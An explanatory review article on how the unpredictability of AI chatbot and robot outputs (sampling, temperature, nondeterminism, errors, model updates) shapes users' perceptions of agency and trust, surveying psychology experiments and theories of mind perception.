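# How output unpredictability shapes users' attributions of agency and trust to AI systems

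## What is unpredictable about an AI system's output, and what do agency and trust mean here?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can reply differently to the same prompt, varying the wording, the examples or the claims. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) collected ten replies from OpenAI's model GPT-4 to a puzzle about three unrelated girls. Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the eldest child in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. The task is to work out who has an elder brother, and the correct answer is Clarissa. One reply named Keira, and the next named Clarissa. Eight of the ten opened by naming Keira, but two of those eight went on to state that Clarissa has an elder brother.

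Output unpredictability is the degree to which a user cannot foresee what a system will say or do, whatever the cause. People often see intentions in things they cannot predict, and psychologists connect this habit with effectance motivation, the desire to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. An assistant whose answers vary might therefore look more like an agent with a will of its own, but it might also just look like a bad tool. Which of these happens has to be tested by experiment, and it affects how far people trust an assistant, whom they blame when it errs and whether they care how others treat it.

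### How a model picks its words

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a procedure called a decoder turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, gives the standard formula for these probabilities. If token i has score z_i, its probability is exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of these values for all tokens, where T is a setting called the temperature.

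Suppose only three options exist, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature T = 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Halving the temperature doubles every score before the exponential is taken, which widens the gaps between the scores, while doubling the temperature narrows them.

| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 | Chance that two draws differ |
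|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 23% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 49% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 61% |

(Rounding makes two of the rows add up to slightly more than 100%.)

Differences between answers that arise in this way are called sampling variability. They grow quickly because each chosen token becomes part of the text the model uses to score the next one. A reply that opens with "Keira" has to continue from that name, which is probably why some of the replies above contradict themselves. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different sequences of twenty tokens. They also describe the effect in AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as write. Given the same customer message, a support agent might ask a clarifying question on one run and recommend escalation to a human on another.

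The model can compute exactly the same probabilities both times. The difference in output then comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose numbers only look random, and not from a change of mind. With the same starting value and conditions, the generator produces the same draws, so the model produces the same text.

### Why answers differ even at temperature zero

As the temperature falls toward zero, the top-scoring token gets nearly all the probability. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software usually picks the top-scoring token every time instead. This removes the random draw, so identical prompts should produce identical text, though on real servers they often don't.

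Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by Horace He for the AI company of that name, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it returns 0, but if it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1. The post argues that the main reason the order changes is server load, not parallel processors finishing in a random order, as is commonly thought. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its load determines the batch size, which affects the order of the additions. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can reverse their ranking, so requests from other users that arrive at the same time can change the wording of an answer.

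Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, while 8 gave it as New York City. After the company switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts matched. The fix reduces speed. In a separate test on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds to do work that the standard software did in 26. Batch size may not be the only cause, since *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites experiments in which outputs differed even with fixed seeds and requests processed one at a time.

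Users have little control over how much a model's output varies, because the big providers are withdrawing the temperature setting from their newer models. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the setting whenever the model's reasoning is on, and they can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra but not in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Release notes* for October 2026 warn that a request that sets the temperature can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, and Anthropic had already blocked non-default values on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0. Jacey (2026) reports in *Gemini 3.6 Flash Migration*, a vendor's guide, that the later Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts a temperature value but ignores it, so a developer who sets it to zero gets unstable output without an error message. These settings are for programmers,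 and people who use the chat window know even less about the temperature. Swoopes and colleagues could not establish what ChatGPT used by default.

### Five sources of unpredictability

Sampling is only one reason a user may fail to predict an answer. Hydari and Iqbal sort the causes by layers of the system, from token sampling to live databases and web pages. Sorting them by the form the surprise takes is more useful for understanding users' psychology, and gives five categories: sampling, sensitivity to wording, errors, expressed doubt and model updates.

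Sensitivity to wording is easy to confuse with sampling. A user may regard a rephrased question as the same question, but the model receives different text and computes different scores, so its output can change even without randomness. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which prompt changes too slight for people to notice pushed the output towards a bias chosen by an attacker.

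An assistant may give the same wrong answer to a question every time, but the user still cannot predict which questions it will get wrong. Asking again is a weaker check than it seems. If eight replies in ten wrongly name Keira, two independent replies will both name her about 64% of the time.

Expressed doubt, or hedging, is wording such as "I'm not sure, but". Unlike the other sources, it is visible in a single answer, because the warning is in the text. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) lists expressions of internal states, including doubt, among the behaviours that may lead users to anthropomorphise a chatbot, that is, to attribute humanlike mental states or traits to it. A hedge could therefore make an answer seem less dependable and the chatbot more like a person.

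Updates can also change an assistant's habits after a user has learned them. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may silently put a new version behind an old name. Announced changes can be just as noticeable. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made an assumption. Updates are also frequent. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 between September 22 and November 9, 2026. Users can stay with an old model only until it is retired, after which requests to it fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice.

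Several of these can produce inconsistency, meaning statements by one system, within one answer or across several, that cannot all be true. Output can also vary without being inconsistent, since two replies can have almost no sentences in common and still agree on every fact.

### What the user notices

Users don't see most of this variation because chat windows usually show one reply at a time. Swoopes and colleagues argue that this leads users to assume the model has one settled answer, an idea they tested by showing people ten replies at once. Users can discover the variation when they ask again, compare answers with a colleague, or notice a contradiction later in the conversation.

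People judge variation differently from software, even when they compare replies side by side. Wu and colleagues generated ten replies to each of 100 prompts with three small open models and asked 2,976 people to rate how similar pairs of replies were in meaning, on a six-point scale. Across all pairs, the correlations between these ratings and four standard automatic measures of similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.75, where 1 would be perfect agreement in rank. For prompts that real users had written, they were lower, between 0.51 and 0.70. The Feynman texts illustrate the difference. A program that compares strings counts 80 different answers, but a reader sees no disagreement at the point where they first diverge, because Queens is part of New York City.

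Even a model with no randomness would surprise a user asking it a question for the first time. So raising a chatbot's temperature is a different experimental change from telling participants that the chatbot is unpredictable, and participants may not notice the higher temperature.

### Agency and experience

"Agency" has many meanings in philosophy, but this research usually uses a narrow one that goes back to a 2007 survey by the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants saw pictures and short descriptions of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God, and judged their mental capacities, such as the capacity to feel fear. The judgements fell along two dimensions, agency and experience. Agency is the perceived capacity to plan, choose and act. Experience is the perceived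 capacity to feel, for example pain or pleasure. Participants placed the robot between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency, but roughly level with a dead person on experience.

Both dimensions describe the observer's judgement, which psychologists call mind perception. People can give a chatbot a high agency score whether or not it plans anything.

Ladak and colleagues asked 975 people in the United States to rate 26 entities, 14 of them AI systems, on scales from 0 to 100. Two questions measured agency by asking how far the entity can make plans and work towards goals, and how far it can exercise self-control. Two more, about pain and pleasure, measured experience. The AI systems scored low to moderate on agency and lower on experience, where ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock.

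This measure could miss an effect of unpredictability because it averages two questions. An assistant that answers erratically might seem to have more goals of its own but less self-control, and its average score would then hardly change. Participants also rated the systems from a picture and a two-sentence description, with no conversation, so nothing the systems said could affect the ratings. This omission matters because Ladak and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both dimensions after reading just three of its replies.

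### Trust, reliance and overreliance

Trust is a user's attitude that they can depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. The two usually go together, but not always. A student with ten minutes left may copy an answer she doubts, and a careful lawyer may think highly of an assistant and still look up every case it mentions. Overreliance is acting on an output when it is wrong, so identifying it requires knowing the right answer. Low trust does not protect a user in a hurry from overreliance.

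### How researchers measure these things

Researchers often measure anthropomorphism with the Godspeed questionnaire, which comes from research on robots. In its anthropomorphism section, respondents rate whether a system seems, for instance, natural or machinelike, conscious, or lifelike. The questions are quick to answer, but they measure a general impression of humanlikeness, which a chatbot can create through style alone. Ibrahim and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro play a human user in conversations with four chatbots, including Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Crowdworkers who read the conversations gave the simulated user 4.46 out of 5 on Godspeed and the chatbots 3.47. Much of that gap must come from the instructions to write like a person. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that most of the humanlike behaviours they tracked first appeared, more often than not, between the second and fifth turns,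 so a questionnaire given after a single reply comes too early to capture them.

Trust scales measure how people say they regard a system, which may not match what they do with its answers. The Human-Computer Trust scale, which Swoopes and colleagues used, has five parts: perceived understandability, technical competence, reliability, personal attachment and faith. A single total can hide opposing changes in these parts. For example, varied answers could plausibly lower the reliability score but raise the competence score, if users take the variety as a sign of wide knowledge.

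To measure overreliance, researchers give people questions with known answers, let the assistant get some of them wrong and count how often people accept its wrong answers. Of the three measures, this is the closest to the harm that worries designers. However, someone who gives a wrong answer after reading the assistant's reply may have made the same mistake alone, so researchers have to collect an answer beforehand or run a comparison group without the assistant. They also have to check how often people accept its right answers, because a fall in agreement with wrong answers may only mean that people have stopped listening to the assistant altogether. The method works only for questions that have a right answer, which excludes much of the personal advice that people seek from chatbots.

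## Why would unpredictability make people see a mind?

Psychologists and philosophers have given several reasons why an unpredictable thing might seem to have a mind. They mostly agree about things that are hard to predict but act sensibly, such as a chess computer. They disagree about things that act at random, and a chatbot can look like either.

### The desire to predict and control

The best-known explanation starts from a basic drive to be competent, which the American psychologist Robert White (1959) described in *Motivation reconsidered* as a drive to affect one's surroundings and deal with them successfully. Harvard University's short biography, *Robert Winthrop White*, contrasts this view with the psychoanalytic theory of the time, which concentrated on sex and aggression. The idea of effectance motivation comes from White's work. A simple example is a baby shaking a rattle over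 and over, which doesn't require seeing a mind in the rattle.

The psychologist Fritz Heider made the link to minds. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked a first group of 34 only to write down what happened. All but one described living beings (birds, in two cases), and 19 told a connected story, such as two men fighting over a woman. The remaining student described the film in geometric terms but called the large triangle "he" near the end.

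Heider later explained why. He wrote that the film, seen only as movement, is "a chaos of juxtaposed items" (quoted by the psychologist Adam Waytz in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, 2013). Once the viewer gives the shapes motives, the movements form a single structure. If the large triangle is a bully, for example, that explains the fight, the chase and the broken walls.

This experiment is weaker evidence about unpredictability than its fame suggests, because Heider and Simmel did not compare a predictable film with an unpredictable one. They had also staged a fight and a chase, so motives fitted the movements well. When they showed the film backwards to 44 other students, which disrupted the plot, all but two still saw human actions, though their stories varied much more. That might mean people see minds even in movements that fit no clear goal, but Heider and Simmel encouraged this answer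 by asking in the questionnaire what kind of person each shape was.

In 2007 effectance became part of a wider theory. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed three causes of anthropomorphism. People anthropomorphise more when knowledge about humans comes to mind easily and seems to apply, when they want to explain and understand what something is doing, and when they lack human company. The second of these is effectance. (*Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) links effectance and the need for company to different dimensions of perceived mind.)

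The effectance explanation starts when a thing does something its user did not expect. The user wants to know why it happened and what will happen next. If the user has no mechanical explanation, assuming that the thing wants or intends something provides both an explanation and a prediction. Waytz, Gray and colleagues (2010), in *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, give the example of a car. The car seems mindless while it responds predictably to the driver, but it might seem to have a mind of its own if it lurches forward during braking.

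On this account, unpredictability matters only because it creates a need to explain, so anything else that creates that need should have the same effect. Some evidence supports this. Waytz describes an experiment in which an electromagnet moved marbles. Participants who controlled the magnet rarely attributed intentions to the marbles, while those without control did so more often. In another experiment, people watched a video of two dogs and anthropomorphised the less predictable one more. People with a strong desire for control anthropomorphised both dogs more than others did. Experiments with gadgets and robots have mostly had similar results.

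The account also implies that knowledge should weaken the effect. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, expect people to attribute less to robots as they gain experience and learn how the machines work. A programmer who knows that a chatbot draws its words from a probability distribution can already explain why an answer changed, and so has less need of another explanation. Unpredictability may also add less for a chatbot than for a marble, because the chatbot's fluent language already makes people think of humans.

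### How assuming a mind could help

Waytz suggests three possible reasons why seeing a mind in a thing would make the world feel more orderly, and these could operate together.

One mechanism is pattern completion, or finding a coherent relationship between things that may be unrelated. In experiments that Waytz cites, some participants received random feedback on a task or wrote about a time when they lacked control. They then saw more objects in pictures of fuzzy dots and more stable patterns in the stock market than other participants did. People can connect scattered actions in the same way, by seeing an intention behind them. Since the pattern need not be real, people could see a mind even in something that behaves at random.

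Another explanation is that people seek information about a machine's goals to help them predict what it will do. If you know that a colleague wants to leave early, you can predict a good deal about her afternoon. The same approach works on a machine only if its behaviour follows something like a goal. A user can learn nothing this way about a random machine, but may take a while to realise it.

The last is induction, which here means reasoning about something unfamiliar from something familiar. People are most familiar with themselves. Young children in cities, for instance, tend to credit animals with human capacities before they have learned much biology. How far someone takes the analogy presumably depends on how similar the thing seems to a person, so they would take it further with a chatbot that writes "I think" than with an alarm clock.

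Seeing a mind in something may not improve people's predictions about it. Waytz reports a study in which participants wrote about some things as if they were human and about others objectively. Afterwards, they felt that they understood and could predict the humanised ones better. The study measured only this feeling, and Waytz leaves open whether their understanding and predictions actually improved. If the feeling alone is enough to sustain the assumption, people could keep seeing a mind in a machine long after doing so had stopped being useful.

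### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the question in terms of usefulness. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer. From the physical stance, you work out its behaviour from the state of its parts and the laws of nature. From the design stance, you assume that it will follow its program and work as its makers intended. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it must believe, given its situation, and what it must want, then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants. Against a chess computer, this means looking for its best move.

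Dennett's chess example shows that whether something is unpredictable depends on how one tries to predict it. By 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, but an opponent could still anticipate their moves fairly often by looking for the strongest one. Dennett expects the intentional stance to work when the other stances are impractical and there is also reason to think the system is well designed for some purpose. Unpredictability is a reason to give up on the other stances, but it gives no reason to expect the intentional stance to work.

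When the intentional stance's predictions fail, he says, we first adjust the beliefs and goals we have attributed, supposing for example that someone did not hear us or does not know English, and only later doubt that the person is rational at all. In extreme cases, behaviour is so unpredictable that we give up the stance and rely on whatever response patterns we have observed. So people revise their picture of a mind after a little unexpected behaviour, and stop using one if there is enough of it.

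People don't always attribute a mind to something because doing so helps them predict its behavior. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley gives the example of a car that won't start: "then you give it a mind. You get angry at it." The car is easy to predict, since it probably still won't start, so the driver seems to want an explanation or something to blame more than a prediction.

Assuming a mind may also be too vague to help predict behavior, because the observer still has to choose the right motive. Phillips and de Visser imagine a robot that moves away when a person approaches. It could seem frightened or polite. A frightened robot should keep retreating if the person follows, while a polite one should stop once there is room to pass.

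### Agency detection and false alarms

Another explanation comes from evolution. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025) summarise the argument that mistaking the wind rustling in the grass for a lion does little harm, while mistaking a lion for the wind can be fatal, so humans may have evolved to detect agents too readily. They suggest that the same tendency helps to explain why people see minds in chatbots.

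If ignoring a lion is 1,000 times as harmful as running from the wind (an invented figure), running is the better choice whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 1,001. But a person can sensibly run while believing there is almost certainly no lion, so the argument still has to explain how cautious behaviour leads to seeing an agent. The stakes also look different for a chatbot, because failing to see a mind in it puts nobody in immediate danger.

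The evidence also fits poorly with the idea that people have an oversensitive detector for other beings. Reinecke and colleagues describe a virtual-reality experiment by Andersen and others in which participants walked through a forest and tried to detect other beings, though none were there. The experimenters told participants that the chance of meeting one was either 5% or 95%, and made the forest either clear or misty. Mist increased the number of false alarms, but participants' expectations mattered most. If people simply had an oversensitive detector, poor visibility should have had a larger effect. The result looks more like ordinary reasoning, in which people interpret unclear evidence in line with what they already believe.

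Reinecke and colleagues think expectations matter for chatbots too. The Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, asked it questions that already assumed it was.

Some researchers also argue that conversation is a strong sign of an agent. In one experiment, an adult spoke to a box covered in brown fur, and the box answered with varying beeps. Infants aged 12 to 13 months then followed the box's "gaze" when it turned, as they would with a person. This suggests that people would still see a chatbot as an agent if it gave the same reply to a question every time, because it would still converse.

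### Randomness as free choice

More directly, people may take randomness itself as a sign of free will. Ebert and Wegner (2011), in *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will*, tested this in two experiments. In one, they prompted some participants to perform a random sequence of actions and others to perform a deterministic one. Those given the random sequence felt they had chosen their behaviour more freely, though both groups were following prompts. In the other, participants watched animated agents and judged random behaviour to be freer than deterministic behaviour, even when most of the randomness came from the agents' environment.

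This explanation doesn't require people to want control and fail to get it. It also fits chatbots, since a user may see a randomly drawn response as the chatbot's choice.

However, someone who acts at random might seem free but still get a low agency score, because seeming free is different from seeming able to plan. Also, the actors in the first experiment were the participants themselves, who hardly doubted that they had minds. Randomness could make someone already assumed to have a mind seem freer without making a mindless object seem to have a mind.

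### An invented example

Suppose a small cart sits on a table. Before each move, an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to put a charging pad on the cart's left or right, and the cart then turns left or right. An observer can try to predict the turns mechanically, by looking for a fixed routine in the earlier ones, or can assume that the cart wants to reach the pad and knows where it is.

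The table compares three carts. The clockwork cart alternates between left and right, the seeking cart turns towards the pad 80% of the time, and the random cart is equally likely to turn either way. The upper rows give the share of correct predictions, and the lower rows give the amount of agency we would expect people to see under each explanation.

| | Clockwork cart | Seeking cart | Random cart |
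|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical prediction | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Prediction from a goal | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Effectance | Low | High | High, at least at first |
| Intentional stance | Low | High | Low |
| Agency detection | Low | High | Depends on what the observer expects |
| Randomness as free choice | Low | High | High |

Assuming a goal gives 30 more correct predictions in every 100 turns for the seeking cart, but none for the random cart. Only the seeking cart therefore passes the kind of test that *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), a mathematical paper on agency, uses. Under this test, treating a system as a rational agent is justified if it improves predictions beyond those from the physical stance.

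Under the free-choice explanation, the seeking cart would also score high, but for a different reason. Coin tosses control the pad and the cart's turns follow the pad, so the sequence of turns looks random to anyone who ignores the pad. Ebert and Wegner's second experiment suggests that people would see free choice in those turns even though the randomness comes from outside the cart.

An observer can also calculate how confident to be. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe a "device" by a mapping from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by the function it optimises. They use Bayes' rule to work out, from a system's behaviour alone, the probability that it is one or the other. A simplified version for the carts needs only two hypotheses, that the cart is seeking the pad or that it is turning at random.

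If eight of the first ten turns are towards the pad, the probability of that exact sequence is 0.8^8 × 0.2^2, or about 0.0067, for the seeking cart and 0.5^10, or about 0.00098, for the random one. The sequence is about 6.9 times as likely to come from the seeking cart, so an observer who started out undecided should now be 87% confident that the cart has a goal. If only five of the ten turns are towards the pad, the observer's confidence should instead fall from 50% to about 10%.

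The observer's initial belief makes a large difference. Someone who was 95% sure of a goal beforehand should still be 67% sure after seeing five turns out of ten. That would help explain why participants who expected company in the virtual forest kept finding it, and it means a random machine can look like an agent for some time to someone who expects one.

The example understates what a mechanical observer can do, because an engineer who found a sensor that steers the wheels towards the pad could predict the seeking cart just as well without mentioning wants. For Dennett this is no objection, because he regards something as an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of whoever is predicting it. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) similarly holds that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and questions whether agents can in principle be told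 apart from non-agents. Even the random cart could count as an agent that doesn't care where it goes. That description fits every possible sequence of turns, so it doesn't help predict the next one.

### What this means for chatbots

These explanations lead to different expectations about a chatbot depending on what varies, provided that the user notices it.

If the wording changes but the conclusion stays the same, the chatbot resembles the seeking cart. A user can't guess its exact sentences but can predict its conclusion by assuming that it is trying to answer the question. Because the intentional stance works well here, the chatbot should seem like an agent. Effectance predicts little extra, because the user can still foresee the part that matters, though this might not hold for a programmer whose software needs the same format every time. On the free-choice view, fresh wording should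 make the chatbot seem less scripted. Agency detection gives little reason to expect a change, since the conversation already provides the cue.

Effectance predicts that an unexpected error will make the chatbot seem more like an agent, especially if the error does harm, because people look harder for explanations of bad outcomes than of good ones. Waytz cites a study of money games in which participants who lost, or received an unfair share, were more likely to think they were playing against an intentional agent than a mindless computer. An error the user has learned to expect should have less effect, and if the chatbot makes the same mistake every time, the mistake should not look like a free choice either.

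For Dennett, whether an unexpected reply suggests a mind would depend on the mistake. If a user asks about Paris, Texas, and gets an answer about France, the user can assume that the chatbot misunderstood, because one false belief explains the whole reply. It is much harder to find a belief that explains a reply naming Keira as the girl with an elder brother and then stating that Clarissa has one, so the user is more likely to think that the program has malfunctioned. In the agency detection account, the interpretation again depends mostly on prior belief, so someone who already suspects a mind may be more inclined than a sceptic to see the error as a slip rather than a fault.

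The disagreement is sharpest when the conclusion changes. Suppose a chatbot advises a user on Monday to accept a job and on Tuesday to refuse it, with no new information. Effectance and the free-choice view both predict that the chatbot will seem more like an agent. On Dennett's account, the user will probably first try to keep assuming that the chatbot is rational, perhaps by supposing that it has changed its mind. But if the advice keeps flipping, such explanations will stop working and the user should come to see the chatbot as random. Both sides could be right at different times, since the first reversal could make the chatbot seem more like an agent and the tenth could make it seem less like one. An experiment that shows people a single contradiction would detect only the first effect.

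## Do unpredictable gadgets and robots seem more mindful?

In most experiments, people attribute more mind to a gadget, animal or robot that behaves unpredictably than to one that behaves predictably. But many of the participants only read a description or watched a video. In two experiments, people interacted with a physical robot; one found weak evidence of the effect and the other found none. None of these studies involved a chatbot, so applying the results to AI assistants is an extrapolation.

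### Computers, gadgets and brain scans

*Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reports the most comprehensive tests. Five studies tested whether wanting to understand and predict a machine makes people see a mind in it, and another tested whether seeing a mind satisfies that desire. Waytz's later chapter summarising this work gives the direction of each result but not its size, so we can't tell from it how much difference unpredictability makes.

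In the first study, people reported how often their computers malfunctioned and how much they saw them as having minds. People whose computers malfunctioned more often attributed more mental states to them. This is a correlation, so the malfunctions need not be the cause. Someone who already thinks of a computer as moody may notice and remember its crashes better, and an old laptop may crash more often and have an owner who has spent more years talking to it.

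The influence could also run in the opposite direction. Roberts, Handley and Polito (2024), in *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, surveyed 289 people in the United Kingdom about the coronavirus. They measured uncertainty by asking people for the possible range of cases and deaths and how long the pandemic might last. People who scored higher on anthropomorphism were less uncertain. Roberts and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may lead people to see intentions, and that seeing intentions may make the world feel less uncertain. If both happen, a survey could find a positive correlation, a negative one or none, so researchers have to vary unpredictability themselves to learn its effect.

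Waytz and Morewedge's team ran three experiments using gadgets and robots that worked either predictably or unpredictably. In all three, participants attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones. According to Roberts and colleagues, participants read descriptions of the gadgets. An advantage of this method is that a description can change how predictable a gadget is and leave everything else about it the same. But readers never have to live with the gadget, so the experiments capture a first impression. Someone who owns an erratic alarm clock might be late for work, look for a loose wire, or work out after a week that it fails whenever the battery is low.

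It is also unclear why the unpredictable gadgets seemed to have more mind. The effectance explanation is that people attributed minds to the gadgets because they wanted to understand them. Chicago Booth's account of the research suggests a simpler possibility, that erratic behaviour "seemed almost human". Unpredictability would then work like a face or a voice, reminding people of humans even if they felt no need to explain the behaviour.

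In one of the three experiments, participants judged the gadgets while in a brain scanner. Unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that is often active when people think about other people's mental states. Nicholas Epley, one of the researchers, told Chicago Booth that perceiving a machine as having a mind of its own "may not be mere metaphor".

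The scans make it less likely that participants were only speaking figuratively on the questionnaire. But the same region is active during other kinds of thinking. The 2010 review by Waytz and colleagues cites a study in which the region responded more when people considered their own present preferences than their future ones. A participant who wondered "would I want this thing in my house?" might therefore produce similar activity without seeing any mind in the gadget.

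In the study of whether seeing a mind helps, people watched short films of animated shapes, a puppy, an alarm clock that moves around and a humanoid robot. They felt that they understood these things better after writing about them as if they were human than after writing about them objectively. One problem is that the two kinds of writing differ in more than anthropomorphism. Writing that the clock wants to escape gives a reason for its movements, which writing that it rolled left and then right does not. A third group could have written a mechanical explanation, for example that the clock has a motor and changes direction when it hits something. If this group had felt that they understood the clock just as well, the benefit would come from having an explanation of any kind.

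### Marbles, dogs and money games

Some of the supporting experiments varied something other than predictability. The marble experiment by Barrett and Johnson (2003) varied control of the magnet. As Waytz describes, the experimenters asked participants to describe the marbles and looked for intentional language in the descriptions. This is a good measure because it doesn't suggest the idea of a mind to participants by asking about one.

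Waytz argues that people with the magnet could predict the marbles and so didn't need to attribute intentions to them. But these participants also knew what was moving the marbles, because they were doing it themselves. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of control, prediction and knowledge of the cause. A participant who watched someone else work the magnet would know the cause without controlling the marbles, and couldn't predict them either if the operator moved the magnet unpredictably.

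The experiment with two dogs by Epley and colleagues (2008) is closer to a test of predictability. Each participant rated both dogs, so the difference can't come from some participants being fonder of dogs than others. But it could come from other differences between the dogs, since a dog that moves unpredictably may also look more playful. People with a strong desire for control anthropomorphised both dogs more, but this supports the effectance theory less than it first appears to. If they were trying to regain a sense of control, we would expect the extra anthropomorphism to go mainly to the unpredictable dog.

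Morewedge's money games (2009) varied how well participants did, and losses and unfair shares made them more likely to suspect an intentional agent. Participants were guessing who their partner was, not deciding whether a computer has a mind. Their guess might be sensible. Suppose, for illustration, that selfish people propose an unfair split 40% of the time and a simple program does so 20% of the time. After an unfair split, someone who had thought the two equally likely should think it 67% likely that the partner is a person.

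The games still matter for the gadget research because they suggest that a bad outcome can make people see an agent even when unpredictability plays no part, and a gadget's breakdown is both surprising and bad for its owner.

### Robots that people expected to meet or actually used

People reading about a stranger's alarm clock have little at stake. Phillips and de Visser write that anthropomorphism depends partly on how important it seems to predict what an agent will do, and prediction should matter more to someone who is about to deal with the agent. Eyssel and colleagues (2011) tested this with a robot. Waytz reports that some participants expected to interact with an unpredictable robot, some with a predictable one, and others with none. Those expecting to meet the unpredictable robot anthropomorphised it most.

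Mubin and Bartneck (2015), in *Do as I say*, objected that earlier studies had relied on a pet dog or on a picture of a robot with some text, so they had people use real robots. Participants gave spoken commands to steer a small LEGO robot to four coloured checkpoints, each of which unlocked one shot at a target. Participants thought the robot understood speech, but an experimenter in another room was operating it. Everyone played one round with a humanoid robot and one with a plainer version on the same wheels.

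The experiment is useful because Mubin and Bartneck tried to separate unpredictability from failure. They assigned each participant to one of four kinds of behaviour.

| | Robot gets the job done | Robot makes uncorrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Obeys every command | Always does the opposite of one turning command |
| Unpredictable | Gets 30% of commands wrong, then corrects itself and says sorry | Gets 30% of commands wrong |

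Participants rated the unpredictable robots as more humanlike, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07, where the usual threshold is 0.05). Uncorrected errors had no detectable effect on the ratings. Taken at face value, these results suggest that unpredictability affects how humanlike a robot seems more than uncorrected errors do.

The evidence is thin, however. Mubin and Bartneck analysed data from only 23 people, about six for each kind of behaviour, and put the statistical power at 44%, so an experiment of this size would miss a true effect as large as the one they observed more often than not. The design also only partly separates surprise from failure. If participants had used all seven commands equally often, a single faulty command would have spoiled about 14% of the commands they gave, compared with 30% for the unpredictable robots. Some participants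 avoided the faulty command altogether, which reduced the errors further. So the unpredictable robots probably made more mistakes as well as more surprising ones. One of them also apologised, which could have raised its rating because apologising is humanlike.

In Mubin and Bartneck's study, people were less patient with an unpredictable robot. They gave it more commands and left less time between them. After each round, the researchers asked participants to help calibrate the robot's hearing by saying whether two tones were the same. The tones always differed, and the task ended only when a participant said they matched, so the time spent on it measured their patience. People who had played with a predictable robot kept going longer, even though half of them had a robot that got one command wrong every time.

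Mubin and Bartneck think the robot's role explains this. Their robot was meant to follow orders, and every surprise slowed the participant down. They cite other work in which people found an unpredictable robot more engaging during a competitive task. An opponent in a game is supposed to be hard to predict. The same behaviour could therefore make a robot seem lively in one setting and defective in another, so an average across settings might show very little effect.

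### A robot that moved at random

The clearest contrary result comes from Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel (2019), in *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*. They analysed data from 53 people who did head movements with QBo, a wheeled robot about 46 centimetres tall with a round head and no limbs. Each person did two sessions a week apart, one in which they and the robot moved in step and one in which they avoided copying each other. The robot led both sessions for about half the participants, and the rest led the robot.

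Heijnen and colleagues compared two ideas. If unpredictability makes a robot seem autonomous, people should see more mind in a robot that doesn't follow their movements. But moving in step could also make the robot seem more like oneself, and therefore more human. The results supported neither idea. Moving in step made no significant difference to people's answers on two questionnaires about the robot's mind, or to how much of a sum of between 2 and 20 euros they gave the robot. Average gifts ranged from 24% to 33% of the sum.

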